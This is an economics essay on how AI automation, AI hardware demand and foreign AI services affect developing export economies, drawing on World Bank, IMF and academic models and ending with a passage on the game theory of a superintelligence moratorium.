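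Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States, so it has the most to lose. The North American trade agreement protects it by letting qualifying goods enter duty-free, and the three members were due to review it in 2026. Malaysia sells less to the United States directly, but many of its chips get there inside servers that other countries assemble.

Vietnam and Thailand also face the risk that American officials will conclude that Chinese goods are being rerouted through them. American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025, while imports from Vietnam, Thailand and several other Asian countries rose. Southeast Asian countries also bought more from China that year. The WTO cites research with data up to 2024 which found that trade through third countries replaced only a small part of the lost direct trade between China and the United States. That research doesn't cover 2025, when direct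 trade fell much more steeply.

### Data centers as foreign investment

Some countries also host the data centers. Data centers accounted for more than a fifth of the world's greenfield investment (foreign investment in new facilities) in 2025. Most of the data center investment went to rich countries, but the World Bank finds Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia among the ten largest recipients.

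An investment figure overstates the money that reaches the host country, just as an export figure does. If a foreign company spends $1 billion on a data center and $650 million of that goes to imported servers and cooling equipment, the host country receives $350 million for land, construction and power connections, most of it within two or three years. Once the center is running, it exports computing if its customers are abroad, but it may employ only about a hundred people, while a factory that costs as much would normally employ thousands.

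Electricity matters more over the long run. AI data centers used 17% more of it in 2025 than in 2024, according to International Energy Agency estimates quoted by the World Bank. In a country with a weak grid, they compete with factories for power. A government that sells cheap electricity to attract data centers could be subsidizing an export industry that employs almost nobody. Malaysia and Thailand have a better case for hosting them than most countries because they also make some of the equipment used in them.

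### Call centers and back offices

Besides manufacturing, countries could turn low wages into exports by selling services abroad. Customers in rich countries pay workers elsewhere to answer calls, process insurance claims, keep accounts and write software. The Philippines built its industry on English-speaking call centers and India built its on software, while Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have become regional hubs. Exporting services requires educated workers and a good internet connection, but not ports or materials such as cloth.

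Generative AI can do a growing part of this work. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) reports that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. That average includes hundreds of millions of farmers and street traders, so it is a poor measure of the risk at a call center in Manila, where the tasks resemble those in a rich country's offices.

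The same arithmetic applies here as for robots and foreign suppliers. If AI takes over 40% of the work in each contract, business has to grow by 67% to keep offshore workers as busy as before. Such growth seems less likely for call centers than for car parts, because bank customers won't phone more often when calls get cheaper. The growth would have to come from companies that now answer their own phones.

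The most detailed evidence so far comes from South Asian job advertisements, which World Bank researchers used to compare hiring at 196,202 firms before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A rise in AI exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 1.6% fall in job postings. The fall was larger at firms with more foreign business, such as the local branches of multinationals, and smaller at firms with no foreign customers. Monthly postings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace.

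The World Bank's explanation is that multinationals cut hiring first because they can easily move automated work across borders. Another possible explanation is the slump in the technology industry. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and American customers cut their budgets just as ChatGPT arrived. The slump would have hurt South Asian firms with foreign customers more than those without. Comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI removes some of the slump's effect, but software work was heavily exposed to both AI and the slump.

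Wider comparisons show less damage. In a study of 84 economies from 2021 to 2025, postings for jobs that AI can replace declined strongly in rich countries, while the effect in poorer ones was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Studies of offshoring disagree. Of three that the World Bank cites, one finds that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries, another finds no measurable effect on American services trade, and a third finds that AI reduced outsourcing on online platforms. Platforms sell single tasks, such as a translation or a product description, which a customer can give to a chatbot the same day. A call center contract runs for years and covers work that AI can't yet do alone, so it probably takes longer to shrink.

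### Are the jobs still growing?

Industry counts for both countries still show growth. The Philippine association for call centers and outsourced office work counted about 1.7 million workers in 2023 and 1.82 million in 2024, and forecast about 1.9 million for 2025. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, put the industry's workforce at about 5.8 million in the year to March 2025, roughly 126,000 more than a year earlier, and expected a similar gain in the year to March 2026.

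Both associations lobby for their industries and have a reason to sound optimistic. By their counts, revenue and jobs in the Philippines both grew by about 7% in 2024. In India, revenue grew by about 5% and jobs by about 2%. The Indian industry had added some 450,000 people in the year to March 2022. India's technology firms are still growing, but they need far fewer new graduates than they did. Hiring was unusually high in 2022, so AI can't account for the whole decline in hiring.

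Employment can rise while job advertisements fall. A call center with 1,000 workers might lose 300 a year, which is common in the business, and hire 400, growing by 100. If it cuts hiring by 20%, it takes on 320 people and still grows by 20. Nobody is laid off, but 80 fewer young people are hired. A further 10% cut in hiring would make the firm shrink, still without layoffs. Young people are affected first, and in parts of the Middle East and North Africa more than a quarter of them are already unemployed, many with degrees.

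Small losses in these industries can also have large effects on growth. In Kenya, finance, communications and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. The World Bank also reports that in developing countries the sectors most exposed to AI gained 2.5 percentage points of employment over roughly a decade ending no later than 2023. Almost all of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the gain offers little reassurance.

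World exports of computer services grew 18% in the first quarter of 2026 and 12% in the second, according to WTO figures reported by 冯. Much of this growth went to rich countries, and the United States is the largest exporter of AI-related services. European exporters are also adopting AI quickly. The WTO estimates that firms using AI sold 52% of the European Union's exports of communications and computer services in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. These firms might have sold as much without AI, but they now compete with Indian software companies that use the same tools.

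Machine translation could help poorer countries enter the customer support market. A support worker in Vietnam or Ethiopia who speaks little English could serve American customers through live translation, which would weaken the Philippines' main advantage over those countries.

### Which countries now depend on AI spending

Taiwan and South Korea have the largest stake, because they make the most valuable parts and keep much of the price. Malaysia has the largest stake among the middle-income exporters, with chip packaging, an established supplier base and its own data centers. Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam export a great deal of AI equipment but keep less of its value, so a fall in orders would cost them less than their trade figures imply. American trade policy is a greater worry for Mexico than a fall in orders.

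China sells fewer goods directly to the United States than it used to, but its exports to Southeast Asia rose by 13.4% in 2025. Some of these exports are parts for equipment that its neighbors sell to American buyers, so China benefits from American data centers even where U.S. tariffs keep out its own finished goods.

AI both helps and threatens Philippine exports. Electronics, mostly chips that the country's factories test and package, make up more than half of its goods exports, and AI spending raises demand for them. But that spending also pays for software that could replace its call center workers, who far outnumber its electronics workers. India is in a similar position, with data center investment and growing phone exports but also millions of technology workers whom AI could replace. Even if both countries benefit from continued AI spending, they would not necessarily benefit from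 faster progress at the frontier.

Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia export almost no AI-enabling goods. If AI investment collapsed, they would lose few orders directly, although a recession in the United States or Europe would still cut demand for their clothes.

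## Who keeps the income that AI creates

A country can keep every export order and still become poorer if the price of its exports falls. Suppose it sells 100 shirts at $5 each and buys rice at $1 a kilo, so the shirts pay for 500 kilos. If machines elsewhere push the price of a shirt down to $4, the same shirts pay for 400 kilos, and the country's customers keep the $100 difference. The country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, have worsened.

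The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could hurt many poor countries at once. They expect it to reduce the need for labor and natural resources, which are what poor countries mostly sell, and to concentrate profits in a few firms elsewhere.

### A richer world with a poorer exporter

In their main model, a developing country owns nothing but labor. It sells simple factory goods to rich countries, which combine them with capital to make the consumer goods that everyone buys. World output is

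Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital (including skills), L is its unskilled labor, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Workers get the rest. A technology that hands some of the workers' tasks to machines raises α.

In an invented example, the world has 200 units of capital and 100 units of labor, and the exporter supplies 20 of the units of labor. A new technology raises α from 0.3 to 0.4.

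| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 123.1 | 132.0 | +7% |
| Income of capital | 36.9 | 52.8 | +43% |
| Income of all labor | 86.2 | 79.2 | −8% |
| Exporter's income | 17.2 | 15.8 | −8% |
| Rest of the world's income | 105.9 | 116.1 | +10% |

These incomes are measured in consumer goods, so they already include the benefit of cheaper products. The rest of the world gains 10.2 and the exporter loses 1.4, so the winners could compensate the exporter seven times over. If everyone lived in one country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers. No government can do that across borders, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz propose global rules on tax and competition.

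The exporter does not always lose. The substitution and expansion effects of robots on foreign suppliers apply here too, and the expansion effect is larger if capital is plentiful enough. The example assumes that the world has 2 units of capital per unit of labor, and labor would gain if it had more than about 4.7.

A country that owns capital also shares in the gains. In this model, a country gains overall if it has more than about 0.88 units of capital per unit of labor, a little under half the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz accordingly name China as a possible winner, since its economy no longer depends on cheap labor. A country that exports clothing and owns few machines falls below that threshold.

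The exporter's income also recovers over time. The return on capital has risen by 43%, so investors will build more capital, which makes each worker more productive. If the capital stock grows by 3% a year and the labor force stays the same, the exporter's income recovers fully after about seven years. After 20 years, the return on capital is back at its old level and the exporter earns 20.1, a sixth more than at the start.

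Korinek and Stiglitz accept this long-run result for an economy with only capital and labor, but doubt that it holds in the real one, where skilled workers or the owners of scarce land and minerals could take all the gains and more. The wage recovery also assumes a single wave of automation. If α rises again every few years, wages may never catch up.

The same algebra applies to countries that export natural resources. If AI lets factories and power grids use less oil, oil exporters can lose income while the world gets richer. Korinek and Stiglitz expect exporters of rare earth metals to fare very differently.

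The argument about winning firms doesn't depend on this model. An AI system is expensive to develop but costs little to supply to each additional customer, and it may improve with the data its users provide. A few firms can therefore serve the whole world and charge more than their costs. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that the countries where those firms are based will become "superstar countries". They add that governments paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and made it freely available, while private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI.

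### When savings move to where the robots are

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the exporter owns no machines. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, instead models a poor region that can buy the same robots as the rich one. "Robots" here means any machine or software that can do a worker's job. The two regions differ only in general productivity, which makes the rich one 15 times richer per person.

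The result depends on how easily robots replace workers. The paper measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of robots, firms use σ percent more robots per worker. Between the two regions this means

rich region's robots per worker ÷ poor region's = (rich region's wage ÷ poor region's wage)^σ

The number of robots per worker in each region depends on wages and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it has 10 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, 100 times as many when σ is 2, and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. The rich region therefore gains more when robots improve, because it already relies on them more.

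Alonso and colleagues modeled a doubling of robot productivity in both regions. With σ at 1, both grew by the same percentage. With σ above 1, both grew in the long run, but the rich region grew more. With σ at 3, the poor region's output fell at first. Its savers lent to the rich region, where robots earned higher returns, so its own stock of factories and equipment shrank for years. Wages fell in both regions, but further and for longer in the poor one.

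The poor region's savers earned interest on those loans, and in the end the region consumed more than it produced. Its income therefore held up better than its output, but the gain went to people with savings. Without lending between the regions, the poor region in the model avoided most of the disruption but also lost almost all of its long-run gain in consumption.

In this version, the poor region falls behind but ends up richer than it was. The paper's extended version, which has two goods and two kinds of workers, is worse for exporters. Robots mainly replace unskilled workers, and the poor region specializes in the good that needs unskilled labor. The price of that good drops, and the region's income can fall permanently, even after investors have time to build more capital.

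Nobody knows σ for AI. Alonso and colleagues compared 43 countries using 2010 data and found that countries with 1% higher factory wages had about 1.65% more robots per worker. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of wages from the effect of what countries make. Germany, for example, has many robots partly because it makes many cars. Changes over time suggest a σ of about 3, but only if Iran, Argentina and Greece, where wages collapsed, are left out. Including them lowers the estimate to barely above 1, which would mean almost no divergence. American studies of computers and software put σ between about 2 and 3.3.

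China has far more robots than the model predicts. If its factory workers earn a fifth of American wages and σ is 2, it should have one twenty-fifth as many robots per worker as the United States. One published estimate puts its robot density at roughly half the American level, and the other at roughly one and a half times that level. Subsidies, cheap credit and a domestic robot industry made up for the weak incentive to automate when wages are low. Another export economy could in principle do the same, but few have China's capital or its home market.

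### Paying for foreign AI agents

The models so far deal with goods. A country can also lose income by buying AI services from abroad. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, considers a country whose firms hand work to foreign AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks such as keeping accounts or answering customers. The firms used to pay local staff. Now part of the money goes abroad, and the country has to earn it through exports. The central relation is

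E = (1 − μT) × YT ÷ (γT + γN × μN)

- E is what residents spend on final goods and services before tax, which equals national income when trade balances.
- YT is the output of the tradable sector, the part of the economy that can export, with the price of its goods set to 1.
- μT is the share of the tradable sector's revenue that goes to foreign agents.
- γT is the share of residents' spending that goes to tradable goods.
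- γN is the share that goes to local services in which agents can do some of the work, such as accounting.
- μN is the share of those local services' revenue that goes to foreign agents.

Residents spend the remainder, 1 − γT − γN, on services that only people provide, such as care.

Residents buy γT × E of tradable output, and the country exports the rest to pay for the agents that work in the tradable sector (μT × YT) and in local services (μN × γN × E). These three amounts add up to total tradable output, YT, and solving for E gives the formula.

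If μT = 0.1, γT = 0.3 and γN = 0.5, and local services use no foreign agents, income is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3.0 times tradable output. If local services then start paying a tenth of their revenue to foreign agents, μN rises to 0.1 and income falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.35, or 2.57 times tradable output. Tradable output would have to grow by about 17% to restore the old income.

With tradable output of $10 billion, income falls from $30 billion to $25.7 billion. The new bill for agents is $1.3 billion, less than a third of the loss. To pay it, the country has to export $1.3 billion of goods that residents used to buy. Residents spend only 30 cents of each dollar on such goods, so their total spending has to fall by $4.3 billion to free up that amount.

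This result assumes that tradable output stays the same and that wages are already so low that people who lose their jobs would rather stay out of paid work than accept less. If a laid-off bookkeeper can find other work at a somewhat lower wage, cheaper AI agents raise the country's total production. The losses Levy Yeyati describes therefore apply to countries where displaced workers stay out of paid work.

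### Why agents do less harm in exports

If exporters rather than local services pay another tenth of their revenue for foreign AI agents, μT rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and income falls to 2.67 times tradable output. Tradable output then has to grow by 12.5% to restore income. Using the agents can itself produce that growth, because it cuts exporters' costs and lets them sell more on the world market, while cheaper local services, such as accounting in São Paulo, don't bring in dollars.

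The increase in exporters' sales varies between countries. With Levy Yeyati's figures from Brazil's 2014 national accounts, a 10% fall in the cost of carrying out tasks raises tradable output by about 16%, which is more than enough in this example. With Mexico's figures, it rises by less than 3%. Mexico's result is low partly because the calculation treats all profits as payment for equipment and land that can't expand. When Levy Yeyati uses the more flexible response that researchers measured in American factories, Mexico gains in many more cases.

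The outcome also depends on how the foreign supplier and the local buyer split the saving. Suppose a person does a task for $10 and an agent does it at almost no cost to its supplier. The supplier charges $1.50 if it keeps 15% of the saving and $6.60 if it keeps 66%.

| Supplier's share of the saving above which more use of agents lowers value added | Local services | Tradable sector |
|---|---|---|
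| Brazil | about 0.15 | about 0.66 |
| Mexico | about 0.17 | about 0.45 |

Value added here is what the country produces minus what it pays for foreign agents, at constant prices. Above these thresholds, wider use of agents lowers value added, however little the agents cost to run. The thresholds also give the maximum price, relative to a person, at which wider use of agents raises value added. In Brazil, an agent must cost less than about 15% of what a person costs in local services, and less than 66% in the tradable sector. A Brazilian accounting firm could therefore cut the cost of a task by 80% and raise its own profit while the country's value added fell.

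These figures don't mean that Brazil is losing now. The accounts predate generative AI, and nobody has measured how many tasks foreign agents do there or how much of the saving their suppliers keep. However, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Levy Yeyati cites, the price of AI output at roughly the level of the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024. Competition evidently passed most of that saving on to buyers. But this is the price of text at an old level of quality, not of a finished task, and the newest models have fewer competitors.

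When prices fall, consumption can rise even if income falls. If AI agents make accounting and customer support much cheaper, residents can buy more with less money. Workers who have lost their wages would not necessarily share in this gain.

Suppliers can also raise their prices later, as going back to human work becomes more expensive. A country that stops hiring junior accountants will eventually have fewer senior ones. Suppose a task costs the supplier $1 to do with an agent, and the supplier keeps half the saving over human work. If a person would do the task for $10, the supplier charges $5.50. If the shortage of accountants raises the human price to $14, the supplier can charge $7.50. A rival supplier with a similar agent would prevent this.

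Falling export prices add to the problem. In the example, if the price of the country's exports also dropped by 10%, tradable output would have to grow by about 30%, not 17%, to restore the old income. An economy whose clothing exports compete with robot-made shirts while its banks and shops subscribe to foreign AI agents would face both losses.

### The World Bank's case for optimism

The World Bank agrees that AI could widen the gap between countries but puts much more weight on what poor countries can gain. When it released its 2026 report on AI, it said the technology could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided they quickly improve power supply, internet access, skills and institutions.

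Its case starts with jobs. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, not far below the 18.7% in rich countries. Poor countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every job at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries.

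The best evidence comes from services that lack trained staff. In Ghana, a text-message math tutor raised pupils' scores by about a year of learning, at a running cost of about $5 per pupil. In a trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, pregnant women and new mothers who used a service that answers questions by text learned more and sought care more often. Small firms are adopting AI too. In surveys of six developing countries, about 20% of formal firms with at least five workers had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States.

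The gains for firms are less certain. An AI business adviser in Kenya helped owners who were already doing well but hurt those who were struggling, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business.

The World Bank also estimates how many jobs in low- and middle-income countries AI could affect by 2035. It counts a job as exposed if AI could do or help with enough of its tasks, even if the job would not disappear and the worker does not use AI.

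| Scenario for 2035 | Assumption | Share of jobs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | Each year 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed | About 25% |
| Moderate progress, with more skilled services | The same, and the mix of jobs shifts toward that of rich countries | Just above 30% |
| Breakthroughs in physical AI | Each year 10% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed | Over 50% |

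The yearly rates are assumptions, not forecasts based on any trend in robotics. The last scenario matters most for export economies because AI reaches many manual jobs in factories and on farms. The 50% would include sewing-machine operators, who hardly appear in the 4.5%.

In the bank's scenarios, adoption changes more than exposure does. The share of people in these countries who use AI could rise more than tenfold by 2035, or nearly twentyfold if they are on course to catch up with rich countries by 2055. Even with the tenfold rise, the gap with rich countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. The starting figures come from ChatGPT traffic, which misses most AI use in China, so the present gap for middle-income countries is probably smaller than 24 points.

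Its growth estimates are similarly lopsided. In the most optimistic case, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing economies and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF working paper, expect advanced economies to gain more even if poorer countries become better prepared and get better access to data and technology. In both the World Bank's estimates and the basic version of Alonso and colleagues' model, a poor country can fall further behind a rich one and still be better off than it would be without AI.

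### Jobs inside the country, prices outside it

The main disagreement is over whether some countries end up poorer in absolute terms, and the two sides measure different things. The World Bank's job figures are based on the tasks people do inside a country and whether AI could take them over or speed them up. Many of the growth estimates it relies on multiply the time or cost AI saves on a task by that task's share of the economy. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the estimated productivity gain is 0.75%. This calculation leaves out changes in the price of the country's exports and the share of the saving that goes to a foreign supplier. The work of Korinek and Stiglitz and of Levy Yeyati covers these two effects.

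The World Bank expects AI to bring Vietnam and Ethiopia small productivity gains and to have a modest effect on employment there, since their export jobs are among the least exposed to it. But a Vietnamese garment worker can lose work to a machine in Ningbo or New Jersey even if AI does no tasks in Vietnam. The bank does say that AI will probably shift trade in favor of countries with plenty of capital, but its exposure figures don't include that shift.

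The two counts can work in opposite directions. Suppose AI makes 16.2% of a country's workers 20% more productive, and that they earn average wages. National output rises by about 3.2%. If the country earns 30% of its income from exports, an 11% fall in those earnings cancels the gain. If foreign suppliers keep a third of the gain, a 7% fall is enough. With the same share going to foreign suppliers, a country that earns only 10% of its income from exports could lose about a fifth of its export earnings before it became poorer. The World Bank's optimism is therefore less convincing for export economies than for countries that export little.

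The two sides also consider different technologies. The 4.5% covers generative AI, which mostly does office work. Korinek and Stiglitz, like Alonso and colleagues, assume machines that replace unskilled labor in general, which is closer to the World Bank's scenario for physical AI. The bank's figures will be the better guide for the next decade if robots still handle cloth and cables poorly, but the models of falling export prices will matter more if robots improve at this.

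The kind of AI that a country buys also affects how much income it keeps. The World Bank favors small models adapted to local needs, many of which run on a phone or a local server. The Kenyan health service runs a Swahili model, adapted from one published by the American company Meta, on its own server, so it pays no foreign supplier for each answer. In Levy Yeyati's terms, that keeps μN close to zero. The bank counted roughly 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries, and about 84% of them adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers. These start-ups keep more of the income if they can build on models that anyone may download. The supply of such models has become less secure, because the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

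## Who gains from slower AI and who gains from faster AI

AI can undercut a country's factories while improving its clinics, schools and firms, and the speed of AI progress determines when each happens. A country that can't prevent the loss of its factory orders may still gain a great deal if the loss comes later.

### What a delay is worth

In a hypothetical example, a country's income starts at 100. It grows by 4% a year while low wages win the country export orders, and by 1% a year after robots end that advantage.

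| Invented example | Income after 25 years |
|---|---|
| Wage advantage ends in year 10 | 172 |
| Wage advantage ends in year 20 | 230 |
| Ends in year 10, but faster AI lifts later growth to 1.8% | 193 |
| Ends in year 10, but faster AI lifts later growth to 3% | 231 |

The ten-year delay leaves income 34% higher, because the country spends ten more years growing at 4% instead of 1%, and (1.04 ÷ 1.01)^10 is 1.34. The benefit vanishes if faster AI lifts growth after year 10 to about 3%, but the World Bank's most optimistic estimate for developing economies adds only 0.8 points a year. That would give 1.8% growth in this example, and the delay would still leave income 19% higher.

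Who gains also depends on how far ahead a government looks. With 3% growth after year 10, the country with faster AI is poorer for 15 years and catches up in year 25. By year 40 it is a third richer, provided that slower AI never brings the extra growth. If slower AI brings the same 3% growth ten years later, the country that has it stays 10% richer permanently.

The 1% figure is based on the assumption that the country finds nothing as good to sell. The essay *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* finds no export that earns foreign currency, employs many people and also makes them more productive over time. Tourism earned Africa $42.6 billion in 2024, about a seventh of what India earns from computer services. Processing farm goods employs few people. Sending workers abroad brings in the most money, $654 billion to poorer countries in 2024, but the Philippines has done this since 1974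 without an industrial takeoff.

Time also helps the workers who lose their jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over the same amount of work, either quickly or slowly. Displaced workers wait for a retraining system that can take only a limited number of people a year, and when the queue is long, some give up.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
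|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced in the peak year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | about 8.7% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8% | 26% |

The faster path is worth it only if AI raises output per worker by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if the time of people who stop working is given no value. In the model, those people live on disability benefits or retire early. Few garment workers in Bangladesh could do either, and most would more likely return to farming or street trade. The required gain peaks at 9.0% but falls to 7.6% when there is very little retraining, because many workers then give up even if adoption is slow. Slower adoption is therefore worth more to a country that uses the extra time to train people.

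Slower AI can't protect low-wage work forever, even if robots stop improving. In the invented shirt example, workers earn $1.20 an hour and the break-even wage is $1.80. If wages grow by 4% a year and workers don't sew any faster, pay reaches $1.80 in about ten years. *AI could keep poor countries poor* gives an example from services: translation rates on Upwork, a freelance platform, fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT's release, even where people kept the work. Slowing AI would stop new abilities from appearing, but the price of existing ones has already dropped steeply and could keep falling.

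### Why a country that wants slower AI still automates

In a hypothetical example, two rival exporting countries both sew by hand, and each can hold back or automate. The invented payoffs below show how well each country does, with Country A's first.

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by automating, because it takes B's orders and gets 4 instead of 3. If B automates, A still does better by automating, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B. So both automate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

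Slower AI progress could remove this dilemma. If robots work so poorly that a country automating alone gets only 2.5, neither country has a reason to start, and both keep 3 without having to trust each other. A government can therefore subsidize the robots already on sale and still hope that robots improve slowly.

The two countries could also agree not to automate. If they play the game every year and each would respond to cheating by automating permanently, a country that cheats gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Governments that care about the future should then keep the agreement. But thousands of firms, not governments, decide whether to buy robots, and Bangladesh has many rivals. China also has its own reasons to automate, since its clothing factories can't find enough workers. If China gains more when both countries automate than when neither does, it has no reason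 to agree. If everyone gained more, for example because cheaper shirts sold in much greater numbers, there would be no dilemma and no case for slowing automation.

Small exporters can't slow frontier AI by holding back their own AI work. The United States and China have more than 90% of the computing capacity for frontier AI, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on these two countries. It proposes a halt led by them and argues that such a coalition could bring in or suppress other developers, with sanctions if necessary.

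### Interests by what a country sells

The frontier pace and the adoption pace affect exporters differently, depending on what they sell.

| Group and example | Frontier pace | Adoption pace | What would reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage assemblers (Bangladesh) | Slower | Slower in China and near buyers, faster at home | Robots stay bad at handling cloth, or AI builds industries for the home market |
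| Suppliers of AI hardware (South Korea) | Faster, as long as it brings orders | Faster everywhere | Spending collapses, or the United States stops needing foreign chips |
| Large automating exporters (China) | Faster for robots, unclear for general AI | Faster at home, slower near buyers | Job losses at home, tariffs, or poorer customers |

Bangladesh, a low-wage assembler, would lose most from better robots, and much of what it could gain from AI, such as tutoring by text message, is already possible. It should want tools that help its own workers sew faster, since these raise the break-even wage, below which workers are cheaper than robots.

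A clothing exporter that benefits from slower AI would instead benefit from faster AI if robots never learned to handle cloth well, because it would get better medicine and teaching without a threat to its main export. Its interest could also reverse if very capable AI offered another way to grow. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that robots will close the factory route to growth for poor countries, but suggests that cheap AI could replace imported experts and let these countries build industries for their own customers. Bangladesh, with about 170 million people, has a better chance of doing this than Cambodia, with about 17 million, but it would still need export earnings to pay for imported machinery.

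Sending more workers abroad is a less reliable option. The Argument predicts that rich countries will want fewer immigrants if machines do more of the work. These countries may also refuse immigrants even when they need workers. Britain opened a visa route to care workers in 2022 and recruited more than 220,000, then closed it to new overseas applicants in 2025 while the care sector still had over 100,000 vacancies.

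**Suppliers of AI hardware.** Companies racing to build the most advanced AI buy more of South Korea's memory chips. A pause in training larger systems would cut those orders, but companies that only run existing AI also need chips. Wide adoption could therefore serve South Korea almost as well as a race, with less risk. According to AI Frontiers, countries with a share of the AI supply chain also have profits they can tax to support displaced workers.

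Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* warns that an American lead in superintelligence could leave middle powers far behind, with the United States producing perhaps 99% of the world's output. It advises South Korea, Taiwan and others to help the United States, and to bargain on the basis that it needs them to beat China. That bargaining power lasts only as long as the United States can't make the chips itself. If faster AI also speeds up the building of American chip plants, South Korea would have less time to bargain, so even a country with full order books has some reason to prefer slower AI progress.

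Countries that assemble both clothes and AI-enabling goods have mixed interests in the pace of AI. Vietnam is one of them, but so much of the value of its electronics exports goes abroad that its interest is closer to Bangladesh's than one would expect from its trade figures.

**Large automating exporters.** China gains from robots that let it keep labor-intensive goods as its workforce ages. AI Frontiers predicts that established manufacturers like China will win because they can afford the machines. But if robots became cheap enough, production would move next to the customers, as happened in the invented shirt example once a robot cell made more than 160,000 shirts a year. China would then want slow adoption in America and Europe.

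A faster race to build general AI is a different matter for China, because it could lose that race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Its government could, without contradiction, want better factory robots soon and slower development of frontier AI.

### Half-capable AI

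The worst case for exporters may be AI that is just good enough to replace their workers. In the invented shirt example, a shirt sewn abroad costs the brand $0.90, of which $0.60 is wages and $0.30 is freight. If a robot near the buyer makes it for $0.89, the brand saves one cent per shirt, while the exporter's workers lose 60 cents in wages. The saving is too small to make anyone much richer, so spending on other goods barely rises.

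The economist Daron Acemoglu uses "so-so automation" to describe machines that are productive enough for firms to adopt but not productive enough to create new demand for labor. Rethink Priorities applies the idea to trade and concludes that such automation would remove the reason for offshoring.

With more capable AI, an export economy would lose more orders but also see larger gains. Suppose a country earns 30% of its income from exports. Its foreign customers use AI to replace part of the work they import, and the same AI makes the rest of the country's economy more productive.

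| Invented example | Imported work replaced | Growth in customers' output | Gain in the rest of the economy | Change in national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 5% | 2% | 1% | about 0 |
| Half-capable AI | 50% | 5% | 2% | −13% |
| Very capable AI | 80% | 100% | 20% | −4% |

Exports fall to 40% of their old level with very capable AI and to about 53% with half-capable AI. The country is still better off with very capable AI as long as the rest of its economy gains more than about 7%. The country would be better off with half-capable AI if foreign suppliers keep most of that gain or if few local firms use AI.

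Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by 0.71 to 1.1% over a decade, while optimists expected 7% or more. Levy Yeyati's faster path needs a 7.2% gain in output per worker to be worthwhile. Although the two measures differ, rushing adoption would clearly not be worthwhile at Acemoglu's figure, and the optimists' figure is close to the threshold. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so Acemoglu's estimate is probably out of date for office work. It is too early to say whether it is also out of date for robots.

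The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It expects milder effects on workers if AI stays narrow, improves gradually and spreads slowly, because people have more time to adapt. That is right as long as AI costs more than the workers it would replace. A robot that makes a shirt for $0.95 takes no orders from an exporter that makes one for $0.90, however many firms test the robot, but a robot that makes it for $0.89 can take them all.

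The timing of any slowdown therefore matters to assemblers. If frontier development paused just after robots had learned to sew cheaply, those robots would continue to spread, while the larger gains from stronger AI would be delayed. Bangladesh would be stuck in the middle row of the table. An earlier pause would protect it more, as long as the pause also covered the AI that controls robots. Rules aimed only at the largest general-purpose models might not cover that AI.

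### The self-interest case for a moratorium

Every country shares the risk that people lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything economically useful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on developing superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, despite the common objection that any state that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

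In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state likelier to get superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. If a pausing state wins, there is none. A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

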